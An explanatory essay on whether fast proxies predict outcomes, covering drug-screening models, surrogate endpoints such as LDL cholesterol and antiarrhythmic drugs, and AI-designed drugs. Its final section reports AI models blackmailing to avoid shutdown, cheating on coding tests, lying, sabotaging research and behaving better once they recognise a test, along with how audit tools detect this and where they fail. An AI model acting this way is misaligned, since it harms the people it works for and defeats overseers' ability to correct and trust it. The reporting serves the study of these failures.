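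Regulators have also become stricter. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, the United States tightened its drug laws, and later scandals led to more requirements, which were rarely relaxed. Scannell now thinks the paper's label for this, the "cautious regulator", was unfair, because regulators reflect what society wants and few people would accept the way doctors experimented on patients in the 1950s. A third explanation is that companies overspent. Drug research was so profitable from the 1960s until about 2000 that they responded to problems by adding money and staff.

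The fourth matters most for the premise. The authors thought that companies had overestimated how much molecular biology and brute-force screening improved a compound's chances of success in people. Scannell and Bosley point out that drug candidates were more likely to fail in trials by the 2010s than in the 1970s. If laboratory tests had become much better at picking good candidates, one might expect fewer failures. But trials had also become harder to pass, partly because new drugs had better competitors, so the failure rate alone doesn't show that the tests were poor.

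Some of the decline in drug research productivity that looks like a problem with tests may be a result of earlier success. When a disease has good, cheap drugs, companies stop looking for more and move to diseases that nobody can treat, such as advanced Alzheimer's, which are often the ones with the worst laboratory tests. As evidence of such a shift, Scannell and Bosley cite *The productivity crisis in pharmaceutical R&D* (Pammolli, Magazzini and Riccaboni, 2011), which examined the industry's decline using data on more than 28,000 compounds.

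### What speed can and can't make up for

Scannell and Bosley built a mathematical model to find out how much the quality of a test matters compared with its speed. It begins with a collection of candidates, of which *A* would win approval if a company developed them fully and *U* would not. A test passes some share of the good candidates, called its true positive rate (TPR), and some share of the bad ones, its false positive rate (FPR). The odds that a candidate is good after it passes are

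odds after the test = (*A* / *U*) × (TPR / FPR)

Each further test multiplies the odds by the ratio of its true positive rate to its false positive rate, measured on the candidates that reach it. The equation does not include the test's speed.

In an invented example, one candidate in 1,000 is good, so the starting odds are 1 to 999. A slow test passes 80% of good candidates and 1% of bad ones, so a pass multiplies the odds by 80. Another test is ten times faster but passes 50% of good candidates and 5% of bad ones, so a pass multiplies the odds by 10. In the time the slow test takes to screen 100,000 candidates, the fast one screens a million.

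| | Slow test | Fast test |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates tested | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Good candidates that pass | 80 | 500 |
| Bad candidates that pass | 999 | 49,950 |
| Share of passes that are good | 7.4% | 1.0% |
| Good candidates among 50 random passes | 3.7 | 0.5 |

If the company can afford to follow up only 50 candidates, it finds about seven times as many good ones with the slow test. The fast test does better if the company can follow up every candidate that passes, because it then finds 500 good candidates instead of 80. But to find even 80 with the fast test, the company would have to follow up about 8,070 candidates, compared with 1,079 with the slow test. No company can afford 8,070 follow-ups when each one is a set of animal experiments or a human trial.

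Combining fast tests can help. Suppose the company has two fast tests that make unrelated mistakes. Each test a candidate passes multiplies its odds of being good by 10, so about 9.1% of the candidates that pass both are good, a higher share than with the slow test. Repeating the same test would not help if it kept passing the same bad candidates.

The example also assumes that the company picks its 50 candidates at random from those that pass. In practice it would choose the ones with the highest scores, and a company that tests more candidates can be choosier. Scannell and Bosley's full model allows for this. Each candidate has a score on the test and a true value in patients, both of which follow a bell curve, and the correlation between the two is the test's predictive validity. At 1, the test ranks candidates perfectly, and at 0 it does no better than chance.

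Stricter selection brings limited gains. The top 1% of scores lie at least 2.32 standard deviations above the average and the top 0.1% at least 3.09, so testing ten times as many candidates raises the cutoff by less than one standard deviation. A low correlation between test scores and performance in patients shrinks this gain further, because a candidate's expected performance is its test score multiplied by that correlation.

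Scannell and colleagues use the model to compare Domagk's few hundred dyes with a modern collection of ten million compounds. On average, the best of 200 candidates scores about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation is 0.8, its expected value in patients is about 2.2. The best of ten million scores about 5.3, but with a correlation of 0.2 its expected value is only about 1.1. They find that the best of the 200 is more likely to work in people, although the other search was 50,000 times larger. The correlations are assumptions, since nobody measured the validity of either kind of test.

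Much smaller differences matter too. Over much of the range that Scannell and Bosley examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 did more to increase the share of good candidates among those selected than testing ten times as many. For example, when one candidate in 1,000 is good and the company tests 10,000, raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles that share from 5% to 10%. To get the same improvement from speed alone, the company would need to test about 40 times as many. Yet most people in drug discovery would consider a difference of 0.1 too small to distinguish from noise. Even telling 0.5 from 0.7 with confidence would require both test and patient results for hundreds of candidates.

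A series of weak tests is often a poor replacement for one good one. In another of Scannell and Bosley's calculations, one candidate in ten is good and each test passes the top tenth of candidates. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good candidate for every 14 screened. Finding one takes 33 candidates with two tests at 0.7, and 70 with three tests at 0.6, because each extra test rejects more good candidates along with the bad. The tests are equally correlated with each other, so the later ones add less new information than independent tests would.

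Adding a test can even make the selection worse when the new test agrees closely with an earlier one but has little connection to the outcome. If a company's assays all agree, that may only mean that they have the same faults.

Faster screening can still help. In the model, testing more candidates does very little when the correlation is low and a great deal when it is high, especially if good candidates are very rare. Scannell told Lubroth that the best thing is "quality plus quantity". Researchers had both with hepatitis C, where they first made a good test and then ran it on a large scale.

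### Did the tests get worse?

The model shows that a modest fall in validity could have cancelled most of the gains from faster screening, but it doesn't show that validity fell. Scannell and Bosley offer this as a hypothesis and suggest how it could have happened. Good tests lead to good drugs, which remove the reason to keep using the tests. For example, laboratory models of stomach acid helped researchers find such effective ulcer drugs that companies now have little use for the models. Bad tests don't produce a cure, so researchers keep using them, and bad tests make up a growing share of those in use.

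Cancer research provides some support. From 1955 the US National Cancer Institute tested compounds on two fast-growing mouse leukaemias, and in 1985 it switched to 60 lines of human cancer cells. Drugs found with such tests cured some rare, fast-growing cancers, including childhood leukaemias, but did much less for most common ones. Drugs that poison dividing cells work best on cancers with many dividing cells. Some blood cancers double in size every one to four days, while some colon cancers take ten weeks or more. Researchers had known since the 1960s that growth rates predicted how patients would respond. The tests were valid for a small group of cancers, but companies used them for many others.

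Animal experiments take much longer than assays and cost far more, but they can also be poor guides to which treatments work in patients, as they were for stroke. By 2007, researchers had reported some benefit in animals from at least 883 stroke treatments. They had tried 97 of them in patients, and only two clearly worked. One of the failures was tirilazad. Researchers typically gave it to animals ten minutes after the stroke began, but patients in the failed trials typically received it after five hours.

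Since 2010 the evidence has been a little more encouraging. Projects are about twice as likely to succeed when human genetic evidence supports their target, and the recent rise in approvals is partly due to rare diseases with simple genetic causes, which researchers can model well in the laboratory. Better tests would explain both facts. But these facts don't prove that worse tests caused the earlier decline, since diseases with a simple cause may also be easier to treat.

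Direct proof is hard because companies try only the candidates that pass their tests. They never learn how many of the rejected ones would have worked, so they can't calculate the correlation across all candidates. The model's results also depend on its assumption of bell curves. Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions and got similar results in many cases but not all.

The antibiotic screens are therefore better evidence for the premise than Eroom's law is. But they also suggest that a fast proxy with low validity can still help a field that can check nearly everything that passes. Drug companies can't, and their weak screens used up money and years before trials in patients stopped most of the bad candidates.

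The screens may have misled managers more than they misled the scientists who used them. A manager can easily show that the number of compounds tested per week has doubled, but the validity of a new assay is, in Scannell and Bosley's words, "an educated guess at best". Scannell told Lubroth that people in drug companies often know a great deal about the flaws in their models but rarely call the models bad, for fear of losing their projects. Companies also have little reason to pay for better models, because once a company publishes early trial results, its competitors can pursue the same target without having paid for the test that identified it.

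## Medical proxies that predicted patient outcomes and proxies that did not

Proxies that doctors measure in patients are easier to check than laboratory tests. A blood test can show within weeks that a drug has lowered someone's cholesterol, but researchers may have to follow thousands of people for years to learn whether the drug prevents heart attacks. If they do, they have both measurements for the same people and can compare them.

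A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in a trial in place of an outcome patients care about, such as living longer. Some surrogates have predicted those outcomes very well, but doctors have killed patients by relying on others that seemed just as sensible.

### Checking a surrogate against outcomes

A proxy can predict which patients will do badly and still be useless for choosing treatments. People with a very high fever are more likely to die of an infection, but a cold bath lowers their temperature without treating the infection.

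In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard for surrogates. Once doctors know a patient's reading on the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell them nothing more about the patient's chances:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

A drug that lowers cholesterol but also damages the liver breaks this rule, because patients who take it do worse than you would expect from their cholesterol. Almost no surrogate satisfies the rule exactly, and a single trial is rarely large enough to show that one does.

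Statisticians therefore also compare many trials. They plot each trial as a point on a graph, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the outcome on the other. If the points lie close to a line, a new treatment's effect on the surrogate is a good predictor of its effect on the outcome. But if every trial tested the same kind of drug, the relationship may not hold for other kinds.

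Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol has one of the best-known quantitative relationships with patient outcomes. A 2010 analysis by the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists pooled 26 statin trials with about 170,000 participants and found that each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL cut the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events by about 22%. A reduction of *d* mmol/L should therefore multiply the rate by 0.78<sup>*d*</sup>, so a drug that lowers LDL by 2 mmol/L should prevent about 39% of these events.

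### Measuring the virus

HIV destroys CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, and people with very few of them are likely to develop AIDS soon. Early HIV trials therefore often used the CD4 count as a proxy for patient outcomes. In the Concorde trial, researchers in Britain, Ireland and France assigned 1,749 people who had HIV but no symptoms to start the drug AZT either immediately or later. Those who started immediately had slightly higher CD4 counts, and the difference lasted. But after three years, 92% of those assigned to start immediately were alive, compared with 94% of those assigned to start later.

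Viral load, the amount of the virus's genetic material in the blood, proved a better surrogate. Mellors and colleagues (1996) followed 180 men with HIV. Within five years, 8% of the quarter with the lowest viral loads had developed AIDS, compared with 62% of the quarter with the highest. That was only a correlation across patients, like the one between fever and death, but trials soon supported using viral load as a surrogate. In an American trial of 1,156 patients, reported in 1997, adding a third drug, indinavir, to two older ones greatly reduced viral load. Of the patients who took indinavir, 6% developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of the rest.

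Regulators now approve HIV drugs largely based on viral load, usually measured after 24 or 48 weeks of treatment. The virus causes the disease and the drugs work by stopping it from multiplying, so a drug that keeps the virus out of the blood will nearly always help unless it is toxic.

Hepatitis C researchers had two good proxies, one in the laboratory and one in patients. The laboratory proxy was the replicon, a shortened viral genome that copies itself in liver cells. Scannell and colleagues explain that before replicons, researchers often couldn't distinguish new viral RNA in infected cells from the RNA they had put in. In trials, doctors tested patients' blood 12 weeks after treatment ended, and patients with no detectable virus were almost always cured. Researchers could therefore learn within months whether a compound that worked in replicons also worked in people.

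### Two kinds of cholesterol

Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles carry cholesterol into artery walls, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles help carry it away, so both had a plausible link to heart disease. By the 1990s, researchers had good evidence that people with high LDL had more heart disease and people with high HDL had less. Each extra 1 mg/dL of HDL was associated with a 2–3% lower risk. Doctors could measure both cheaply in the same blood sample. Nobody could have told from this evidence that LDL was a much better surrogate for patient outcomes than HDL.

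Outcome trials distinguished the proxies that predicted patient outcomes from those that did not. In 1994 Scandinavian researchers reported on 4,444 patients with heart disease who had taken either a placebo or simvastatin, a statin that lowers LDL cholesterol, for about five years. Of those on the placebo, 12% died, compared with 8% of those on simvastatin. Drugs that lower LDL in other ways also prevented heart attacks, including ezetimibe, which blocks the absorption of cholesterol in the gut, and evolocumab, an antibody that helps the liver remove LDL from the blood.

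Researchers had high hopes for torcetrapib, a drug that raises HDL by blocking a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to other particles. Its maker, Pfizer, gave a statin to 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease and gave half of them torcetrapib as well. After a year, torcetrapib had raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL by 25%. Pfizer stopped the trial early, in December 2006, because 93 patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 59 on the statin alone.

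Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, so its failure could have been specific to that drug. Three other companies tested drugs with the same target that had less effect on blood pressure. Every drug in the table except simvastatin was added to other treatment, usually a statin, and the trials did not all count exactly the same events.

| Drug | LDL | HDL | Heart attacks and similar events |
|---|---|---|---|
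| Simvastatin | −35% | +8% | 34% fewer |
| Ezetimibe | −23% | +1% | 6% fewer |
| Evolocumab | −59% | +8% | 15% fewer |
| Torcetrapib | −25% | +72% | 25% more |
| Dalcetrapib | Little change | About +30% | No clear difference |
| Evacetrapib | −31% | +133% | No clear difference |
| Anacetrapib | −17% | +104% | 9% fewer |

Raising HDL cholesterol seems not to have helped patients. The drug anacetrapib doubled HDL, but its modest benefit was about what one would expect from its effect on LDL and similar particles alone.

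LDL predicts outcomes much better, though not perfectly. Evolocumab prevented only about half as many events as statin trials would predict from its effect on LDL, probably because the trial lasted about two years and the benefit grows with time. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by about 0.5 mmol/L, which should have prevented about 12% of events. Evacetrapib's lack of benefit is harder to explain, since it lowered LDL about as much as simvastatin did. One suggestion is that it mostly removed cholesterol from LDL particles without reducing their number, and that the number matters more. In a trial of 2,763 postmenopausal women with heart disease, hormone treatment lowered LDL by 11% and raised HDL by 10% but did not reduce heart attacks.

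### Heart rhythm drugs that killed patients

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the wrong part of the heart. People who have more of these beats are more likely to die suddenly because their heart loses its rhythm altogether. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, and by the 1980s many doctors prescribed them, hoping to prevent sudden death. Some thought giving such patients a placebo would be unethical.

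The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this practice. Its researchers first gave the drugs to every patient, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats stopped to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo. The drugs had therefore succeeded on the surrogate in every patient in the comparison.

In the part of the trial that tested encainide and flecainide, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug died within an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. Some of the additional deaths came from the rhythm problems the drugs were supposed to prevent. The extra beats may have been mainly a sign of a damaged heart. The drugs also slow the electrical signals that coordinate the heartbeat, and in damaged muscle this can set off a deadly rhythm. Doctors had been unlikely to notice the harm in their own patients, because heart disease was an obvious explanation when someone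 who had already had a heart attack died suddenly.

### Stroke drugs and the limits of a good model

Most of the nearly 900 stroke treatments that helped animals were never tested in patients, and almost all of those that were tested failed. AstraZeneca's NXY-059 had an unusually strong record in animals. A trial with about 1,700 patients found a small reduction in disability, but a second trial, with about 3,300, found no benefit.

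Scannell and colleagues list many differences between the animals and the patients. Researchers usually measured the size of the damaged area in the animals' brains, while doctors measured what patients could still do. White matter, the brain's wiring, makes up about half of a human brain but less than a tenth of a rat's. The animals mostly lacked the high blood pressure and diabetes common in elderly stroke patients, and some of the anaesthetics they were given may themselves protect the brain. Researchers who knew which animals had received the drug could also exaggerate its effect.

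But animal experiments did help predict how the stroke drug alteplase, which dissolves the clot that causes the stroke, would work in patients. In well-run mouse studies, it works if given within about three hours of the stroke, and in patients it works within about four and a half. Scannell and colleagues call the conditions under which a test predicts human results its domain of validity. Some of the experiments on tirilazad, which animals received within minutes, might have predicted the results for patients treated just as fast, but hardly any patients can be treated that quickly.

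### Evidence from human genes

Some people are born with a gene variant that does roughly what a drug would do. Cohen and colleagues (2006) found 85 Black Americans with a broken copy of the gene for PCSK9, the protein that evolocumab blocks. Their LDL was 28% lower than other participants', and only one developed heart disease over about 15 years, compared with nearly 10% of Black participants without the mutation. Voight and colleagues (2012) studied a genetic variant that raises HDL without much effect on other blood fats. If HDL were protective, carriers should have had 13% fewer heart attacks, but they had about as many as everyone else.

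Genetic evidence helps researchers choose drug targets more generally. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) matched 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease with 81,939 known links between genes and traits. They counted a project as having genetic support if variation in the target's gene was linked to the same disease or a very similar one. Projects with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase I to the market as projects without it. The ratio was 3.7 for genes that cause inherited disorders, where the gene's role in the disease is usually clearer.

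The size of the genetic effect made no measurable difference. A variant that raises someone's risk only slightly can still point to a protein that a drug can block almost completely.

*ct-validation* (Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the main result but found that its size depends on how researchers count drug projects. Genetic support multiplied the chance of success by 2.65 and 2.92 in two carefully curated collections of trials, but by only 1.52 in a much larger collection pooled from public registries. Part of the difference arises because the overall success rate in the pooled data was 36% instead of 14%, which leaves less room for one group to do several times better than another.

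Scientists found most of the genetic links in these studies after companies had chosen their targets, so the results don't directly show what happens when a company picks targets by genetics. King, Davis and Degner (2019) partly addressed this in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, finding that evidence from inherited disorders also predicted later successes.

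A genetic link to a disease usually doesn't lead to a drug. For type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues found that approved drugs targeted four of the 19 genes that cause inherited forms of the disease, but only two of the 645 genes linked to diabetes more recently. In projects that genetics had motivated from the start, the first trial came an average of 13 years after the link was discovered.

### Whether AI has made drugs better or only faster

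Rentosertib is further along in development than any other drug designed with generative AI. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and is often fatal within a few years. Insilico used its software to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, this took 18 months, and the first safety tests in people were complete 30 months after the search for a target began.

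The next trial gave 54 patients rentosertib and 17 a placebo for 12 weeks. Doctors measured forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial* reports an average gain of 98.4 mL on the highest dose and a loss of 20.3 mL on the placebo. Only 18 patients were on the highest dose, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Insilico then skipped the larger phase II trial that usually comes next and planned a phase III trial in China.

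Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient's dose in that trial on 9 September. The trial is to follow 320 patients for 52 weeks each. Insilico's chief executive told Clinical Research News, in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026), that the company can find a candidate in 9 to 18 months, but after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic". The Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026) reports that the trial's main measure is the yearly decline in lung capacity, so even this phase III trial relies mainly on a surrogate.

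One drug is little evidence about AI in general, but success rates are now available for groups of AI-discovered drugs. ProMarket describes a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen such molecules. Between 80% and 90% passed phase I, compared with about half of drugs historically, but only about 40% passed phase II, which is close to normal. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026), a newer analysis, found a similar pattern when comparing small companies' drug projects that had used AI with those that had not. The AI projects had a 75% success rate in phase I, well above the others, and about the same rate as the others in phase II. Too few had reached phase III to compare.

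Phase I trials mostly test the molecule, while phase II trials mostly test whether acting on its target helps patients. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* therefore concludes that AI is good at designing molecules with good drug-like properties but has not yet made it easier to know which targets matter. Genetic evidence showed the opposite pattern in Kostiuk and colleagues' analysis, raising the chance of passing phase I by only 8% but the chance of passing phase II by 59%.

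Even the phase I advantage may not be due to AI. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, Bender and colleagues argue that most AI projects use familiar targets and chemistry, which are less likely to cause safety problems.

Roland reasonably counters that if AI had merely pushed weak drugs through phase I, more of them should have failed in phase II, and they didn't. A drug with a 40% chance of passing phase II has a 34% chance of passing both phases if its chance of passing phase I is 85%, and a 20% chance if it is 50%. That would be a large improvement, but the evidence comes from few trials. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites a phase II success rate of 40% for AI-focused companies and 29% for the industry, but the AI-focused companies had completed only ten trials. Four successes in ten trials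 would be compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 69%.

Bender also led *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a perspective in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*. Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, gives a co-author's account of its argument. Scientists know more than a million molecules that bind to a biological target, but only a few thousand drugs are on the market. Much AI work goes into finding more binding molecules because data for that are plentiful, but better results in phase II trials would improve productivity most. The perspective calls the evidence for clinically relevant impact "disappointingly limited". Shaywitz argues that researchers could still use AI on a large scale once they had shown that a laboratory measurement predicts what happens in patients, but showing this takes a lot of work, as Shaywitz found while working on such measurements at the drug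 company Merck.

### When a proxy deserves trust

The good proxies in these cases lie on the causal path to the outcome. HIV causes AIDS and LDL helps clog arteries, whereas HDL and extra heartbeats seem to be mostly signs of something else. This is hard to know in advance, because people had plausible explanations for all four. A proxy on the causal path can also mislead when a treatment has other effects, as with torcetrapib, which lowered LDL but increased deaths.

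Researchers need to compare a proxy with patient outcomes across several kinds of treatment. Statins reduce inflammation as well as LDL, so statin trials alone could not show that lowering LDL was what mattered. Trials of ezetimibe and evolocumab, which lower LDL by other mechanisms, made that much more likely. Scannell and colleagues recommend that companies check laboratory tests in a similar way, by seeing whether a test correctly ranks drugs whose effects on patients, good and bad, are already known. This is practical only for diseases where many drugs have already reached human trials.

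Researchers also have to keep comparing a proxy with patient outcomes, because one that worked for older treatments can fail for a new one. Evacetrapib's failure, for example, gave researchers a reason to count LDL particles as well as measure the cholesterol in them. In drug development such feedback can take decades, and people don't always look for it. Scannell and colleagues cite a review of company briefing documents for 28 compounds entering phase I trials. Fewer than a third of the documents gave any reason for the choice of animal tests.

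## How behavioural evals are run and what they predict

Behavioural evals are the fastest feedback loop in alignment research. After researchers change how they train a model, an eval can show within hours whether the model lies less often, but they may wait much longer to learn how it treats real users. This speed makes evals a good place to test the third premise, that nobody knows how well alignment's fast proxies predict the outcome.

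### A fixed benchmark

In the simplest kind of eval, every model answers the same questions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions that Tice and colleagues published. Each describes a fictional AI with a chance to misbehave and offers two actions, one more aligned than the other. The misbehaviour ranges from flattering a user to seeking power. A program can count the aligned answers, so the score is ready almost as soon as the model has finished.

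A model that picks the right answer on a multiple-choice test may still act differently when carrying out a task, so researchers also write longer scenarios. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes one in which the model works as an assistant at a fictional company and learns that it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing the chief technology officer. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, like leading models from other companies, were surprisingly likely to attempt the blackmail.

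Such scenarios are quick to run but slow to write. They also go out of date because, like coding benchmarks, they can leak into later models' training data. Anthropic points out that models can also improve until a test no longer measures anything interesting.

### An automated audit

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI model tests another. The researcher writes only a seed, a short description of a situation to try. In one seed for Sonnet 4.5, a user asks a coding tool for chemistry advice, and it gradually becomes clear that the user makes methamphetamine and wants to make more.

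An auditor model turns the seed into a test. It invents the user, writes the target model's instructions and makes up the results of any tools the target tries to use. If the target doesn't cooperate, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A third model, the judge, reads the whole transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on qualities such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). It explains its scores by citing particular messages. Researchers can sort the transcripts by score and read the worst ones.

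A full audit with the current version of Petri uses more than 170 seeds with up to 30 turns each, according to Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Petri*. It typically takes a few hours and costs a "non-trivial" amount in model usage fees, though the researcher's own part can take minutes. For the comparison of leading models in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran 181 seeds on every model and three judges scored every transcript, producing 1,086 sets of scores per model.

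Researchers use Petri to find out what a model might do. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a related tool that measures how often a model does one particular thing. The researcher describes a behaviour, such as encouraging a user who claims to communicate telepathically with a pet. One model works out what the description covers, then invents many situations that might provoke the behaviour. A model plays out each situation with the target, and a judge scores the results. Gupta and colleagues designed and generated benchmarks for four behaviours in only a few days, then ran them on 16 models.

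A full round of research also includes retraining the model. Researchers at Anthropic often shorten this step by training an existing model a little further on a small dataset, so they can compare many versions of the data.

### The fall in misbehaviour during 2025

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gives the best case for this loop in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). Early in 2025 Leike was worried enough to write a memo to colleagues. Companies were training models much more heavily with reinforcement learning, with some alarming results. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most such models would blackmail someone to avoid replacement.

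Leike now says that the memo "didn't age well". In automated audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September, behaved much better than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had in May. It scored more than 50% lower than Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's overall measure of misaligned behaviour. Opus 4.5 did better again in November. Models from OpenAI and Google improved at around the same time, and Leike considers GPT-5.2 about as aligned as Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* reports a similar result using judge models from all three companies, so the result is unlikely to be due to Claude judges favouring Claude models.

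Leike says a few new sets of training data brought the rate of blackmail and similar behaviour down to essentially zero, and that it has stayed there. Within six months, researchers found the problem, tried solutions, measured the results and released better models. Leike calls automated auditing very imperfect but the best measure of alignment available, and adds that scores on fixed evals and users' impressions also improved.

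### Checking the auditor and the judge

To test whether Bloom's judge agrees with people, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of several models. Claude Opus 4.1's scores were closest to theirs, with a rank correlation of 0.86. It may have helped that they had refined the judge's instructions partly by correcting mistakes made by Claude models. They also secretly instructed models to show ten odd habits, such as becoming more and more cheerful during a conversation. For nine of the ten, Bloom distinguished the instructed models from the same models without the instructions. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as much.

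The choice of auditor can change the result. When GPT-5 ran the conversations, the model with the cheerful habit scored only about one point higher than the ordinary model, compared with about six points for other auditors. On a test of whether models favour themselves when judging, the ranking of four Claude models changed considerably with how much reasoning the evaluator did, although Sonnet 4.5 was nearly always rated the least biased. This matters because proxies are used to rank candidates.

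A judge can also score a transcript correctly when the behaviour in it is weak evidence of the trait being tested. In Petri's simulations, models given a lot of freedom sometimes tried to report their employer to outsiders. Anthropic found that some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. This suggests that the models were following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm. If so, the whistleblowing score partly measures how a model continues a story.

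Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing validity in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, because they knew which models were saboteurs. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. A researcher who normally audits new Claude models then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and classified all five models correctly.

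Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts, including some in which the model stated its intention to sabotage, but it disappeared in averages over thousands of conversations. All five models were somewhat erratic, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. The feedback loop therefore still depended on a person reading transcripts. The test was also relatively easy, because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide from an audit or to recognise one.

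### When the model recognises the test

AI models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and this evaluation awareness can change how they behave. In about 52,000 runs of the blackmail scenario and others like it, Sonnet 4.5 acted deceptively only twice. But it was also much more likely than earlier models to remark that the situation looked like a test, which makes the result harder to interpret.

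The UK AI Security Institute found that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in an evaluation in 16.6% of test scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. But when the institute asked directly whether a situation was a test, Sonnet 4.5 was about as accurate as its predecessors, so older models may have recognised many tests without mentioning it. Apollo Research found no strategic deception in its tests of Sonnet 4.5 but couldn't rule out that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests.

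Anthropic tried to find out how the model would behave if it did not suspect it was being tested. Its researchers had identified patterns in the model's internal activity that seemed to represent ideas such as "this is fictional" and "this is a test". They suppressed these patterns one at a time and ran the evals again.

| Eval | How often Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misaligned actions normally | Highest rate with a pattern suppressed |
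|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one scenario, the model had been sharing a company's secrets and could delete the evidence. Normally it refused and did not mention a test. When researchers suppressed one pattern, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that it may have suspected a test in the normal runs without saying so.

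The suppression may also have damaged the model's reasoning, or weakened its ideas about ethics along with its ideas about tests. Suppressing ten random patterns produced no misaligned actions, so general damage is a less likely explanation. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool anyone, and thinks that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its principles.

Leike estimates that evaluation awareness played a minor part in the improvement during 2025. On the artificial temptations, Sonnet 4 had misbehaved about 11% of the time, and in the worst case most of Sonnet 4.5's improvement disappeared. On research sabotage, Sonnet 4 had misbehaved more than 40% of the time, and nearly all the improvement remained. Leike also points to Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic removed a training dataset that had made the model much more likely to suspect it was being tested. The finished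 model was both less suspicious and better behaved. This supports Leike's view that most of the improvement was real, which could not have been known from the zero scores alone.

Anthropic decided not to publish full results from the same kind of scenario for its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The system card explains that the model recognised the tests so often that the results could not show how it would behave in a real emergency. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour.

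Researchers have responded by making tests more realistic. *Petri 2.0* rewrote its seed instructions and filtered out implausible messages, which reduced mentions of testing by a median of 47.3% on Claude models. But when the researchers hid the temptations among more routine material, some models failed to notice them, and a model that misses a chance to misbehave gets the same good score as one that resists it. For chatbots, OpenAI takes real ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model write the last reply. This is much more like real use, but only covers situations that users have already created.

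None of these methods reliably detects a model that recognises a test and doesn't mention it. Reading a model's written reasoning helps only partly, because that reasoning is useful but often misleading, as Anthropic acknowledges in the Sonnet 4.5 system card.

### Training for the test

Evaluation awareness may partly be a side effect of training models to fix problems that evals found. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on situations much like those in its evals, and suspected that this was why the model recognised the evals.

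In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) started with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved an average of 22% of the time across three tests covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They had Claude generate situations similar to those in the tests, and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted the temptation to misbehave. This reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

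On these tests alone, the problem looked almost solved. Kutasov and colleagues then ran automated audits covering a wider range of behaviour and found no reduction in misalignment. They call this sort of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer. The same pattern appeared on a larger scale in Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone but, in situations unlike its training, misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 did.

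Another dataset consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. These conversations look little like the tests, because the AI has nothing to gain and no tools to use. Yet the dataset reduced misbehaviour on the tests just as much with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model did best overall on the separate audit. Most of the dataset's advantage came from a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the model still misbehaved 19% of the time.

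Training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through further reinforcement learning.

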